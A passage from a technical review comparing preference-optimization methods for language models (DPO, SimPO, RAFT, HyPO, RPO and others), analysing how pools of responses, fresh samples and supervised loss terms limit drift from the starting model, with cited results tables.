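The reverse KL figures are tiny compared with the 55 nats that Ahrabian and colleagues measured for DPO, and they don't grow with response length. No response can become more than N times as likely as it was, because it has to appear among the N samples to be selected. But responses can become far less likely. With N = 64, a response from the bottom half of the ranking is selected only if all 64 samples come from the bottom half, which practically never happens. Best-of-64 therefore adds almost nothing to the model's behaviour, but it can remove any behaviour that the reward model ranks low, as the forward KL shows.

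The bound applies to the target distribution, which the trained model may not match. Suppose the dataset has one winning response per prompt and training continues until the model always produces it. If the starting model gave that response a log-probability of −100, the KL on that prompt is now 100 nats. The bound holds for the trained model only if it learns the distribution that the winning responses came from, which requires many prompts and not too many passes over them.

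### Repeating the imitation

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) turned best-of-N imitation into a training method. The current model generates K responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picks the best response to each prompt, and the model trains on those responses with an ordinary supervised loss. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) also builds its training set from the model's own samples. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) applies a simplified version of ReST to maths and programming, alternating between generating samples and training on them.

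A fixed pool limits drift in each round, but the limit grows as rounds accumulate, so a small limit on one round may still allow large drift over many. Two perfect rounds of best-of-8 are equivalent to one round of best-of-64, which has a limit of 3.17 nats. RAFT took 15 to 18 rounds to converge with K = 8, and 15 perfect rounds would raise the limit to about 30 nats.

Even so, RAFT's models performed well without a KL penalty. Dong and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF prompts and compared RAFT with PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. They measured perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts held-out text, on the dataset's preferred responses.

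| Training | KL coefficient | Reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | – | 0.77 | 3.78 |
| PPO | 0.1 | 2.08 | 4.16 |
| PPO | 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.47 |
| RAFT, K = 8 | 0 | 2.14 | 3.92 |
| RAFT, K = 8 | 0.1 | 2.03 | 3.95 |

When RAFT ranks samples, it can apply a penalty by subtracting β times each sample's log-ratio to the starting model from its reward. A larger penalty reduced KL and lowered reward somewhat, but perplexity and the diversity of the text hardly changed. The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵, 20 times the highest rate in SimPO's chosen settings, so a low learning rate doesn't explain the result. Imitating the model's own good samples seems fairly safe. The comparison with PPO is less reliable, because PPO updated only a small set of added weights while RAFT trained the whole model, and because perplexity on stored text can fail to detect new patterns in the model's own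 output.

The bound also holds only if the model being trained wrote the pool. In another experiment, Dong and colleagues trained GPT-Neo-2.7B on winners written by LLaMA-7B. GPT-Neo's reward rose from −1.23 to 0.74, compared with 0.21 when it learned from its own samples. The stronger model's pool worked better because it moved GPT-Neo towards LLaMA, and the best-of-N formula does not limit how far GPT-Neo can move in that direction.

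### Between imitation and contrast

Methods such as DPO and SimPO also lower the probability of the rejected response. This can shift probability to responses outside the pool, so the best-of-N limit no longer applies. With two responses per prompt, a model trained to imitate the preferred one has a target within 0.19 nats of the starting model, but training on the same two responses with DPO puts no limit on how far the model can drift.

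RRHF and SLiC-HF combine the two approaches by adding a supervised loss to a ranking loss. The ranking loss switches off once the preferred response is far enough ahead, leaving only the supervised loss for that pair. The downward push therefore stops on any pair the model learns to rank correctly, whereas in DPO it weakens but never stops. Both methods should allow less drift than DPO, but the best-of-N bound doesn't apply to either, because the ranking loss can move probability out of the pool before it switches off.

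A fixed pool of responses needn't come from the starting model. Dong and colleagues describe *RRHF* (2023) as gathering responses from a range of sources and fine-tuning on those with high rewards. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) show that their method can learn from human feedback collected for a different model. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* describes SLiC-HF's supervised loss as a way to stop the model straying from its supervised starting point. The loss can do that only if the responses the model learns to imitate resemble what the starting model would write.

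Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, isolated the effect of lowering the probability of bad responses. They built a toy problem in which a response is a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. They then trained policies offline in four ways: best-of-N imitation, reward-weighted imitation, IPO, and best-of-N imitation plus a term that lowers the probability of bad responses. Adding the term closed most of the gap in reward between imitation and IPO, but it also increased the KL divergence from the starting policy. The pool of responses was the same with and without the term, so the extra drift came from lowering the probability of bad responses.

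Supervised training on preferred responses keeps a model close to its starting distribution, which is a disadvantage when the best responses are ones the starting model rarely writes. In experiments with language models, Tajwar and colleagues based the reward on response length. DPO did much better than supervised training when shorter was always better, but the two did about equally well when the ideal length was already the starting model's average. Supervised training can therefore suit a developer who wants only a modest adjustment, but probably not one who wants behaviour that is unusual for the model.

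### What the pool has to cover

Researchers who study offline learning use the word "coverage" for how well a dataset represents the responses that a policy might produce. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use it to explain why DPO can drift when online RLHF doesn't. They assume that the reference model wrote the pool, and define global coverage as a limit on how much any policy could raise any response's probability:

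$$\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\le\; C \qquad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

This condition is very strong. It holds if the reference model gives every possible string a probability of at least 1/C, but there are so many strings that C would have to be extremely large.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs this condition, even if it learns the true rewards almost perfectly on the reference model's own responses. In their example, the reference model can produce responses 1 and 2 but never response 3. Suppose DPO underestimates the rewards of responses 1 and 2 by 0.01. With β = 0.1, each then gets about 90% of the probability it should have, and the missing 10% goes to response 3. The reverse KL is infinite because the reference model gives response 3 a probability of zero.

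A language model never gives a string a probability of exactly zero, but the KL can still be large. If the reference model gave response 3 a probability of 10⁻²⁰, that response would still add about 4 nats to the KL, and no realistic pool would contain it. A similar result has been proved for IPO.

Online RLHF avoids the problem because its KL penalty, measured on fresh samples, covers response 3 too. If the reward model's scores lie between −*R* and *R*, the best policy satisfies

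$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\le\; \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

The reference model has no KL penalty, so a policy can improve on it only if its gain in reward exceeds its own penalty, which is β times its KL divergence from the reference. If rewards lie between −*R* and *R*, the gain is at most 2*R*, so the divergence is at most 2*R*/β, or 20 nats when *R* = 1 and β = 0.1. The data then need to cover only policies within that distance, a condition Song and colleagues call local coverage.

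The weak point in this comparison is that the proof assumes limited rewards for RLHF but not for DPO. Without that limit, RLHF fails on the same example, because a reward model could give response 3 an enormous score. Song and colleagues defend the difference by pointing out that developers routinely clip or normalise a reward model's scores, while nothing similar bounds the reward implied by DPO's log-ratios. That defence seems fair, but the result concerns the ideal policy for each objective, and a short training run reaches neither. They also note that KL only weakly limits individual responses, so local coverage isn't necessarily easy to achieve.

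Poor coverage doesn't always lead to bad responses, because the model's parameters link responses in the training data to those outside it. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses that lie along a line, with response 2 midway between the others and all three equally likely at first. If the data rank response 2 above response 1, training moves the policy along the line towards response 3, which the data don't contain. Once the log-probability gap between the first two reaches 2 nats, response 3 has about 87% of the probability and response 2 has fallen from 33% to 12%. This shift helps if quality keeps improving along the line but hurts if it peaks at response 2, and the pool has no data on response 3 to show which is the case.

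### Adding fresh samples to DPO

Song and colleagues propose Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) to fix the coverage problem. HyPO keeps DPO's loss on the stored pairs and adds a reverse KL penalty on responses newly sampled from the policy. These responses need no labels. The team trained Pythia models for one epoch to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and GPT-4 judged the summaries.

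| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

As expected, the KL penalty reduced KL, and win rates also rose. Plain DPO moved far, even though it trained for one epoch on a fixed pool with a reference model in the loss. The summaries were at most 53 tokens long, so DPO's KL was at least 0.85 nats per token for the smaller model and 1.3 for the larger one, two to three times what Ahrabian and colleagues found with Phi-3. When training continued for five epochs, HyPO again limited the movement better than DPO.

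The effects were milder in a test that trained only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. DPO lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO lowered it only to 8.09. The two methods' averages on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning differed by less than 0.2 points.

### The same loss with fixed and fresh responses

HyPO adds both a penalty and fresh samples, whereas Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, changed only the source of the responses and used the IPO loss throughout. Offline runs trained on stored pairs, while online runs trained on pairs that the current policy had just generated, labelled by a preference model trained on the stored pairs. An 11-billion-parameter model served as the true judge. The policies had 770 million parameters,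 and the four datasets covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat.

A fixed pool of responses didn't prevent over-optimization. In both online and offline training, quality rose and then fell as KL from the starting model grew. At the same KL, the online policies were generally better, and their best results were higher on all four datasets, even though the researchers tried many more settings for the offline runs.

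Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better simply because its responses are more varied. They saved all the data an online run had generated, shuffled it and trained a new policy on it offline. In its original order, this data would have reproduced the online run exactly. After shuffling, it was little better than the ordinary offline data, except on the chat dataset. Light shuffling did no harm, so the responses have to come from a policy close to the current one, but not necessarily identical to it.

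The result changed when IPO was replaced with best-of-2 training, which simply imitates the better response in each pair. The shuffled data then worked about as well as online training. This fits the distinction between imitation and contrast. Copying a good response helps no matter when it was written, but making a response less likely does little to improve the policy's output if the policy no longer produces that response or doesn't produce it yet.

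A contrastive loss doesn't draw a policy towards the pool in the way that imitation would. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues trained offline with IPO on pairs from the end of a successful online run. The resulting model was only slightly better than the starting model and far worse than the policy that had written the pairs. A pool that anchored the model should have pulled it towards that policy. Training worked much better on pairs in which at least one response came from the starting model.

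Offline training taught the policies to rank 60–70% of the stored response pairs correctly. The online policies stayed slightly below 50% but wrote better responses. The preferred responses became less likely in every run, with the largest drops in the offline runs. The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as policy size increased to 3 and 11 billion parameters.

Tajwar and colleagues also found that fresh samples help, but mostly when good responses are rare under the starting model. When the ideal length was already the average one, the age of the samples made little difference. Combining fresh samples with a contrastive loss worked best in their toy problem and in the length experiments where the ideal length was far from the starting point. Both studies used small or older models, and they show that online training improves the model more for a given amount of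 drift, not that it drifts less.

### Taking the pool away from SimPO

These comparisons used losses with a reference model. Çağatan and Akgün come closest to removing the pool from a reference-free method. They took the entropy-regularised objective behind SimPO, which gives a policy a bonus for spreading its probability widely, and ran it online, with the model writing new responses throughout training. The reward for each response was

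$$r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where r_φ is the score from a learned reward model. For comparison, they also trained with the usual KL penalty. The task was again TL;DR summarisation, with Pythia models of three sizes and GPT-4o-mini as judge. They tried six entropy coefficients, from 0.01 to 0.5. The table shows the outcome with the entropy bonus at each learning rate.

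| Model | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | over-optimised | stable | – |
| Pythia 2.8B | over-optimised | over-optimised | over-optimised |
| Pythia 6.9B | over-optimised | stable | – |

With the KL penalty, training was stable at 10⁻⁶ for all three sizes. The entropy bonus doesn't explain the stable runs, because the 1B model did about as well at 10⁻⁷ with the bonus's coefficient set to zero. No coefficient made the 2.8B model better than it was after supervised training.

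KL from the starting model grew roughly linearly for the 1B and 6.9B models, without an immediate collapse. The 2.8B model was badly over-optimised at similar KL values, so no single KL threshold for over-optimisation applies to every model. Çağatan and Akgün also measured the KL between one policy and the next. It stayed bounded with the KL penalty but kept growing with the entropy bonus, even in runs that looked healthy early on.

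The KL penalty grows as a policy moves away from the reference model, which discourages further drift, whereas the entropy bonus grows when the policy generates text to which it assigns low probability. With β = 0.1, a response whose average log-probability is −5 per token receives a bonus 0.4 larger than one at −1. Incoherent text tends to be improbable, so the bonus can reward it. The bonus rose during training in the over-optimised runs and shrank in the stable ones.

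Two controls test this explanation. One tightens the training algorithm's clipping, which limits how far a single update can change the probability of a sampled response. If large updates were the problem, tighter clipping should solve it. But the 2.8B model still drifted and over-optimised when the clipping range was cut from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001.

They also reversed the sign of the entropy term, so that training rewarded probable text. The 1B model then trained well at 10⁻⁶ with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1, and 0.05 gave win rates competitive with the KL penalty. This suggests the entropy bonus had caused much of the trouble at that size. But no coefficient worked for the 2.8B model. Small ones stalled its progress and large ones led to over-optimization. This is the reverse of what happened at 1B, and it is hard to explain.

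Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO works offline because the stored responses and the fixed margin substitute for a reference model, and that this protection disappears online. This is plausible, but the experiment changed too many things at once to confirm it. Going online added a learned reward model, which the policy can exploit, replaced SimPO's loss with a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and removed the margin. They ran each setting with only one random seed, so the odd behaviour of the 2.8B model might be partly due to chance. They also describe their account of the mechanism as correlational.

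The paper's own offline runs are another reason for doubt. SimPO over-optimised the 1B model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ offline as well as online, so the fixed pool didn't prevent over-optimisation at that rate. Online training failed most clearly on the 2.8B model, but the paper has no offline SimPO run at that size for comparison. A cleaner test would train with SimPO's loss on stored pairs and on newly generated ones, with everything else equal, as Tang and colleagues did with IPO.

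## What does a supervised loss term hold in place?

A contrastive loss can push probability out of the pool, so a natural remedy is to add some imitation back. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} \;-\; \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The second part is the supervised loss term, with coefficient λ. Whether this term keeps the model near its starting point depends largely on who wrote the preferred responses.

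### An anchor to whatever the data contain

If the responses come from a distribution μ, the expected supervised loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] \;=\; \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \;+\; H(\mu)$$

Training can't change the data's entropy H(μ), so lowering the supervised loss means lowering the forward KL from the data to the policy. If the starting model generated the responses, this is the forward KL from the starting model to the policy. In that case, the term has no effect on average at the first step, because the policy already fits the data. As the policy moves away from the starting model, the term pulls it back.

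If another model or a person wrote the responses, the supervised loss term pulls the policy away from the starting model. Suppose the starting model answers briefly 90% of the time and at length 10% of the time, and the data contain 20% brief answers and 80% long ones. A policy that fits the data perfectly has a reverse KL of 1.36 nats from the starting model.

When the starting model wrote both responses in each pair, the preferred responses are a best-of-2 selection, and their distribution is still very close to the starting model's. A supervised loss term on those responses therefore keeps the trained model close to the starting model. If the term uses GPT-4's answers instead, it pulls the model toward GPT-4.

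Imitating other models' answers can make a model worse. In *SLIME*, Afanasyev and Iov (2026) gave three small models supervised training on part of UltraFeedback before any preference training. This helped two of them but lowered Qwen3-4B's MT-Bench score from 5.95 to 5.40. Qwen3-4B had more to lose because it had already received instruction training.

The source of the responses also matters in plain DPO. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) trained two Baichuan2 models on maths problems and counted the answers that GPT-4 judged fully correct. The "own" responses for both models came from the 33-billion-parameter one, because the smaller one couldn't produce enough good answers.

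| Preferred response | Rejected response | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Own | Own | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Dataset solution | Own | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Own | Other model | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Dataset solution | Other model | 26.8% | 46.6% |

The second combination that includes a dataset solution was the worst for the smaller model. Pairing a dataset solution with the model's own wrong answer, which Yan and colleagues describe as common in industry, produced almost no gain. A supervised term would pull the policy even harder towards those dataset solutions.

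Even with the right data, the term only weakly discourages new behaviour, because forward KL increases little when the policy adds outputs that the data lacks. With λ = 0.03, a new behaviour that makes up half of the policy's output adds only 0.02 to the loss.

### A push that doesn't fade

DPO's own push on a pair weakens as the gap widens. With *w* = σ(−βΔ) for the weight on the pair, gradient descent on DPO plus a supervised term pushes the two log-probabilities with strengths

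$$\text{preferred: } \beta w + \lambda \qquad\qquad \text{rejected: } -\beta w$$

With β = 0.1, DPO's push on the preferred response starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.0007 once the gap reaches 50 nats. A supervised term with λ = 0.005 pushes by a constant amount, so it is a tenth as strong as DPO at the start and about seven times as strong at 50 nats. Yan and colleagues likewise point out that as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, DPO's gradient on the preferred response vanishes while the supervised term's does not.

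The "3D" in the paper's title stands for a drastic drop in the rejected response's likelihood, degradation of training into merely suppressing that response, and dispersion of probability onto unseen responses. The paper illustrates all three with a small network that chooses among ten responses to each of four prompts. Over 500 epochs of DPO, the preferred responses first became more likely and then less likely, while the two responses missing from the data gained probability.

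Part of their explanation is that the gradient on the rejected response becomes enormous while the gradient on the preferred one disappears, but this is true only of derivatives with respect to probabilities. With respect to log-probabilities, the two gradients are always equal in size and opposite in sign. In their own appendix, they find token-level gradients of the same scale for both responses. The case for the supervised term still holds, because its gradient persists after DPO's has vanished, whichever derivative is used.

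The term also counters likelihood displacement. For the earlier pair, whose gradients have lengths 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.8, one step changes the preferred response's log-probability by −0.6β*w* + λ, in units of the step size. With β = 0.1, λ has to exceed 0.03 at the start to prevent a fall, but only 0.007 once *w* has dropped to 0.12. With a small λ, the preferred response's log-probability may therefore fall early in training and recover later.

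In the same example, the supervised term also raises the rejected response, by 1.6λ, because the two responses have so much in common. It raises the preferred response by less, so it slightly narrows the gap that DPO is meant to widen. This is one source of the trade-off between stability and learning the preferences.

### Imitation as pessimism

The most developed theory of the term comes from Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. To guard against inflated rewards for responses outside the data, they choose the policy that does best under the least favourable reward model that still fits the data reasonably well:

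$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\;\Big\{\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal D}(r) + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y_b) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]\Big\}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal D}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the stored pairs, *y* comes from the policy, and *y_b* comes from a baseline distribution that the developer chooses. The baseline is needed because comparisons determine only differences between rewards. If the policy gives high probability to a response that is absent from the data, the inner minimisation can assign that response a low reward and still fit the data almost as well.

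Nobody could run this search over reward models directly, but it simplifies. Under certain conditions on the class of reward models, the maximum and minimum can swap places. For a fixed reward, the best policy is then the reweighted reference model from the DPO derivation, and its value is β log *Z(x)*. What remains besides the data loss is

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[-r(x,y_b) + \beta \log Z(x)\big]$$

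DPO writes the reward as β times a log-ratio plus β log *Z(x)*. Substituting this expression cancels *Z(x)* and leaves −ηβ log π(*y_b*) plus a constant. The result is DPO plus a supervised loss, weighted by ηβ, on the baseline's responses. Liu and colleagues call it Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO).

The guarantee concerns any target policy that the data cover. "Cover" here means that a reward model's average error on the target's responses, relative to the baseline's, is at most a constant *C* times its root-mean-square error on the stored pairs. With *N* pairs, RPO's shortfall in true reward against the target is then, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

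$$\frac{(1+e^{R})^2\,(C^2+1) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{target}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\sqrt N}$$

where rewards lie between 0 and *R*. This is a much milder requirement than the global coverage that Song and colleagues showed DPO needs, because only the target has to be covered. The constants are not mild. The factor (1 + *e^R*)² is about 14 when *R* = 1 and about 22,000 when *R* = 5. The swap of maximum and minimum also works most naturally for convex classes of reward models, and neural networks of a fixed size don't generally form one.

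The theorem limits lost reward but does not directly limit drift, and the KL term in its bound is the target policy's, not the trained policy's. The theory also allows any choice of responses to imitate, as long as the data cover the baseline. Liu and colleagues mention imitating the starting model's responses, which would give the forward-KL anchor, but in their experiments they imitate the preferred responses.

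Their toy example shows that a policy can avoid bad responses without staying close to the reference model. The reference model gives responses *a*, *b* and *c* probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the only comparison prefers *a* to *b*. Any policy that never produces *b* minimizes DPO's loss, including one that splits evenly between *a* and the worthless *c*. Adding the supervised term leaves only the policy that always produces *a*. That policy is clearly better, but it is only slightly closer to the reference model, with a reverse KL of 0.80 nats compared with 0.86 for the even split.

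The theory also implies that the supervised loss term should weaken as the number of comparisons, *N*, grows, because more data reduces the need for pessimism. The prescribed η and β both shrink roughly as 1/√*N*, so the coefficient ηβ shrinks roughly as 1/*N*.

Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two seven-billion-parameter models, with η = 0.005 and all other settings the same as for DPO. RPO kept the log-probability of preferred responses notably higher than DPO did, but the gains in quality were small.

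| Measure | Zephyr-beta series: DPO → RPO | Zephyr-gemma series: DPO → RPO |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.28 → 7.38 | 7.69 → 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 21.2% → 23.3% | 15.4% → 15.5% |
| Direct comparison, RPO's win rate | 56% | 54% |

The direct comparisons used 150 prompts each, so a win rate of 56% is about one and a half standard errors from a tie. In the first series, the preferred responses came from UltraFeedback and were written by other models. The higher log-probabilities therefore show that the policy stayed closer to UltraFeedback, but not necessarily to its own starting distribution. The paper doesn't report KL.

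### How other methods build it in

SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO include a supervised term by design, and DPO-Positive (DPOP) includes a related term. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the preferred response's log-probability. In each row, *w* is that method's own logistic weight, which starts near one half and shrinks towards zero as the model increasingly favours the preferred response over the rejected one. For ORPO, the push applies to the average log-probability per token, and *p* is the exponential of that average.

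| Method | Push while the pair is undecided | Push once the preferred response is far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | β*w* | 0 |
| DPO plus supervised term | β*w* + λ | λ |
| SLiC-HF | 1 + λ | λ |
| CPO | β*w* + λ | λ |
| ORPO | 1 + λ*w*/(1 − *p*) | 1 |
| DPO-Positive, preferred response below its starting probability | (β + λ)*w* | 0 |
| DPO-Positive, otherwise | β*w* | 0 |

SLiC-HF switches most cleanly from contrast to imitation, because its contrastive loss falls to zero for a pair once the preferred response is more likely than the rejected one by a set margin, leaving only the supervised term. Some versions apply that term to a separate set of reference completions instead of the preferred response, which pulls the model toward the source of those completions.

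In CPO, the contrastive term's gradient gradually shrinks, while the supervised term keeps raising the likelihood of the preferred responses. ORPO reverses the balance between the two terms, making the supervised one much larger. If λ is 0.1, *w* is one half and *p* is 0.3, the comparison adds only 7% to the supervised term's upward pressure on that likelihood. ORPO is best understood as supervised training with a small penalty on the rejected responses, and its policy should end up near the preferred data.

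DPO-Positive works differently. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, write its loss as

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta - \lambda\max(0,\,-\rho(y_w))\big)$$

where ρ(*y_w*) is the preferred response's log-ratio to the reference model. The penalty applies only when the preferred response has become less likely than it was at the start. Unlike a supervised term, it therefore never rewards the policy for making that response ever more likely, and its anchor really is the starting model's probability, whoever wrote the response.

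The penalty's weakness is that it sits inside the sigmoid, where a large enough fall in the rejected response's log-likelihood can offset it. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, suppose the preferred response's log-likelihood has fallen by 10 nats and the rejected response's by 110. The argument of the sigmoid is then 5 and the weight is below 0.01, so training barely adjusts the likelihood of either response. Chen and colleagues give a similar reason for preferring penalties outside the sigmoid, though they also found that, throughout training, λ = 5 kept the preferred responses' log-likelihood from falling.

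### How large should the coefficient be?

The most direct evidence for DPO is a sweep of λ in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026). They started from a Llama-3-8B model with supervised training and tried values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.03 did best on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Pairs ranked correctly by the policy's own probabilities |
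|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
| DPO plus supervised term, λ = 0.03 | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |

This gain is modest and slightly overstated, because Yuan and colleagues chose the coefficient on the same benchmark. They report scores only for the best coefficient, so we can't tell how sharply performance falls at higher or lower values. Their method, which ignores the reference model's margin on pairs where that model favours the rejected response, reached 28.8% and 28.5% without a supervised term.

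The effect of λ = 0.03 depends on whether the supervised loss is averaged or summed over tokens. Yuan and colleagues stopped at λ = 0.5 because the weighted supervised loss then roughly matched DPO's loss at the start of training. DPO's loss starts at log 2, or 0.69, so the unweighted supervised loss must have been about 1.4. That is plausible as an average per token but impossibly low as a total for a response of a few hundred tokens. For a 200-token response, λ = 0.03 on the average equals 0.00015 on the total, which is about 3% of the weight DPO initially puts on the response's log-probability at β = 0.01.

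RPO's best setting is similar. Its formula multiplies the total log-probability by ηβ, and DPO's initial push is β/2, so η = 0.005 makes the supervised push 1% as strong as DPO's at any β. If the code follows the formula, two groups whose coefficients look quite different both settled on a supervised term one to three percent as strong as DPO's initial push.

The supervised term has an effect despite being so weak because DPO's gradients on two similar responses largely cancel in the parameters they share, while nothing cancels the supervised gradient. The supervised gradient also points in much the same direction from step to step.

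The best proportion can be far higher when the preferred data are much better than anything the model produces. *Reg-DPO* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2025) trained video generators with real videos as the preferred examples and generated ones as the rejected examples. Results improved as the supervised term grew, then levelled off when its effect on training was about as strong as that of the DPO term. Supervising only the preferred videos also stabilized the model's errors on both preferred and rejected videos. A large supervised term is acceptable here because drifting towards real footage does no harm. That reason probably applies to language models too, but the proportion itself doesn't, because video generators train on prediction errors instead of token probabilities.

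### The cost of holding too tightly

Chen and colleagues provide a useful, largely unintended ablation. The method they call CPO divides by length and includes a margin, which makes it SimPO plus a supervised term. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on the models' own responses, using either a reward model or a language-model judge to pick winners, and scored the results on AlpacaEval 2 with Mixtral as the judge.

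| Model | Who picked the winners | SimPO | SimPO plus supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Reward model | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| Llama | 8B judge | 66.8% | 82.9% |
| Llama | 70B judge | 85.3% | 79.7% |
| Mistral | 8B judge | 57.4% | 47.4% |
| Mistral | 70B judge | 61.1% | 48.6% |

The supervised loss term lowered the score in four of the five comparisons, usually by about 10 points. In the other it raised the score by 16, which may be due more to a poor SimPO run than to the term. The coefficients tried, 0.1 to 0.5, amount to 2% to 40% of SimPO's push on an evenly matched pair, depending on β. The low end of that range is roughly where the best DPO settings were, and the high end is far above them.

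The drawback is clearer with DPO-Positive. With winners from the 70B judge, it raised Llama from 47.6% to 54.2%, while DPO reached 73.1%. It raised Mistral from 25.0% to 41.3%, while DPO reached 67.8%. The search used values of λ between one and fifty times β, so as soon as a preferred response became less likely than at the start, the upward push was at least double the downward one. This keeps the policy near its starting point, but it also means the policy learns fairly little.

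Yuan and colleagues' benchmark table supports the same conclusion. CPO and SLiC-HF had lower length-controlled win rates than DPO in all four of their settings, and SimPO had higher ones. This is weaker evidence about the supervised term, because CPO and SLiC-HF, as tested there, use neither length normalisation nor a reference model. CPO's raw win rate beat DPO's in two of the settings, which suggests that long answers partly explain its lower length-controlled win rates.

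Weakening the downward push on rejected responses has a similar drawback. Yan and colleagues gave the rejected response its own, smaller β and tested the model on Chinese poems with strict rules of form. With the preferred response's β fixed at 0.1, lowering the rejected response's β below about 0.08 no longer improved results reliably. They suspect that the method then resembles supervised training and generalises less well.

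### Allowing a limited fall

Chen and colleagues noticed that the best checkpoints had usually lost some log-likelihood on the preferred responses. As it fell during training, win rates rose and later declined. A term that forbids any fall therefore rules out the best policies along with the worst. Their alternative, budget-controlled regularization, permits a fall of up to δ nats and penalises only the excess:

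$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,-\rho(y_w)-\delta)\big]$$

They set λ to 1 and tried δ from 1 to 8. DPO's initial push is at most 0.05 at their values of β, so the penalty is effectively a hard limit. Even the largest allowance, 8 nats, is only 0.04 nats per token over a 200-token response.

This term is more clearly connected to drift than most. If the preferred responses were ordinary samples from the starting model, the forward KL could exceed δ by no more than the average excess. Chen and colleagues used the best of five samples, so this bound holds only approximately for their runs, and it still barely restricts new behaviour.

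Scores barely changed on AlpacaEval 2, where adding the budget moved DPO from 73.1% to 74.4% for Llama and from 67.8% to 67.4% for Mistral. SimPO has no reference model, so its version penalises an average log-probability below a fixed threshold. With Llama, this version scored 85.9%, compared with 85.3% for plain SimPO. It ended with an average of −2.03 nats per token on the preferred responses, compared with −2.47 for plain SimPO. But on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult technical questions, it lowered Mistral's score from 70.8% to 63.1%. In most settings, the budget seems to maintain quality with less displacement, which is useful if one cares about drift.

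Afanasyev and Iov's method, SLIME, instead keeps the supervised term and adds a floor under the rejected response. It uses no reference model. For each token of the rejected response, it adds a penalty of

$$\lambda_l\,\mathrm{softplus}\big(-\log \pi_\theta(t) - \delta\big)^{p}, \qquad \mathrm{softplus}(z) = \log(1+e^z)$$

With δ = 1.25 and *p* = 2.5, the penalty starts to matter when a token's probability falls below about 29%, and it is about 36 times larger for a token at 0.1% than for one at 10%. It is meant to keep the model from unlearning the correct grammar and sound partial reasoning that rejected responses also contain. The contrastive part shuts off once the preferred response leads by 1.5 nats per token, after which only the two stabilising terms act on the pair.

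Removing each part in turn from a Gemma3-4B run gave these scores.

| Version | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Full SLIME | 6.15 | 13.1 |
| Without the supervised term | 5.21 | 11.1 |
| Without the floor on rejected tokens | 5.74 | 12.1 |
| Without the soft margin | 5.80 | 11.2 |
| Without the hard margin | 5.90 | 12.4 |

Removing the supervised term had the largest effect, lowering MT-Bench by 0.94. Each version ran with a single random seed, and changing only the exponent *p* moved MT-Bench between 5.66 and 6.15 in no clear order, so the smaller differences could be noise. The 0.94 drop is less likely to be. It makes sense that a supervised term matters more in SLIME than in DPO, because without it nothing in SLIME's loss keeps up the probability of the preferred response once the margin is met.

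Preference training with SimPO lowered the same Gemma model's Arena-Hard score from 7.6 to 0.7. This fits Afanasyev and Iov's argument that a loss based only on the margin lets a model unlearn good responses. However, they used one fixed setting for each baseline, and SimPO is sensitive to its settings.

### Anchoring to a separate dataset

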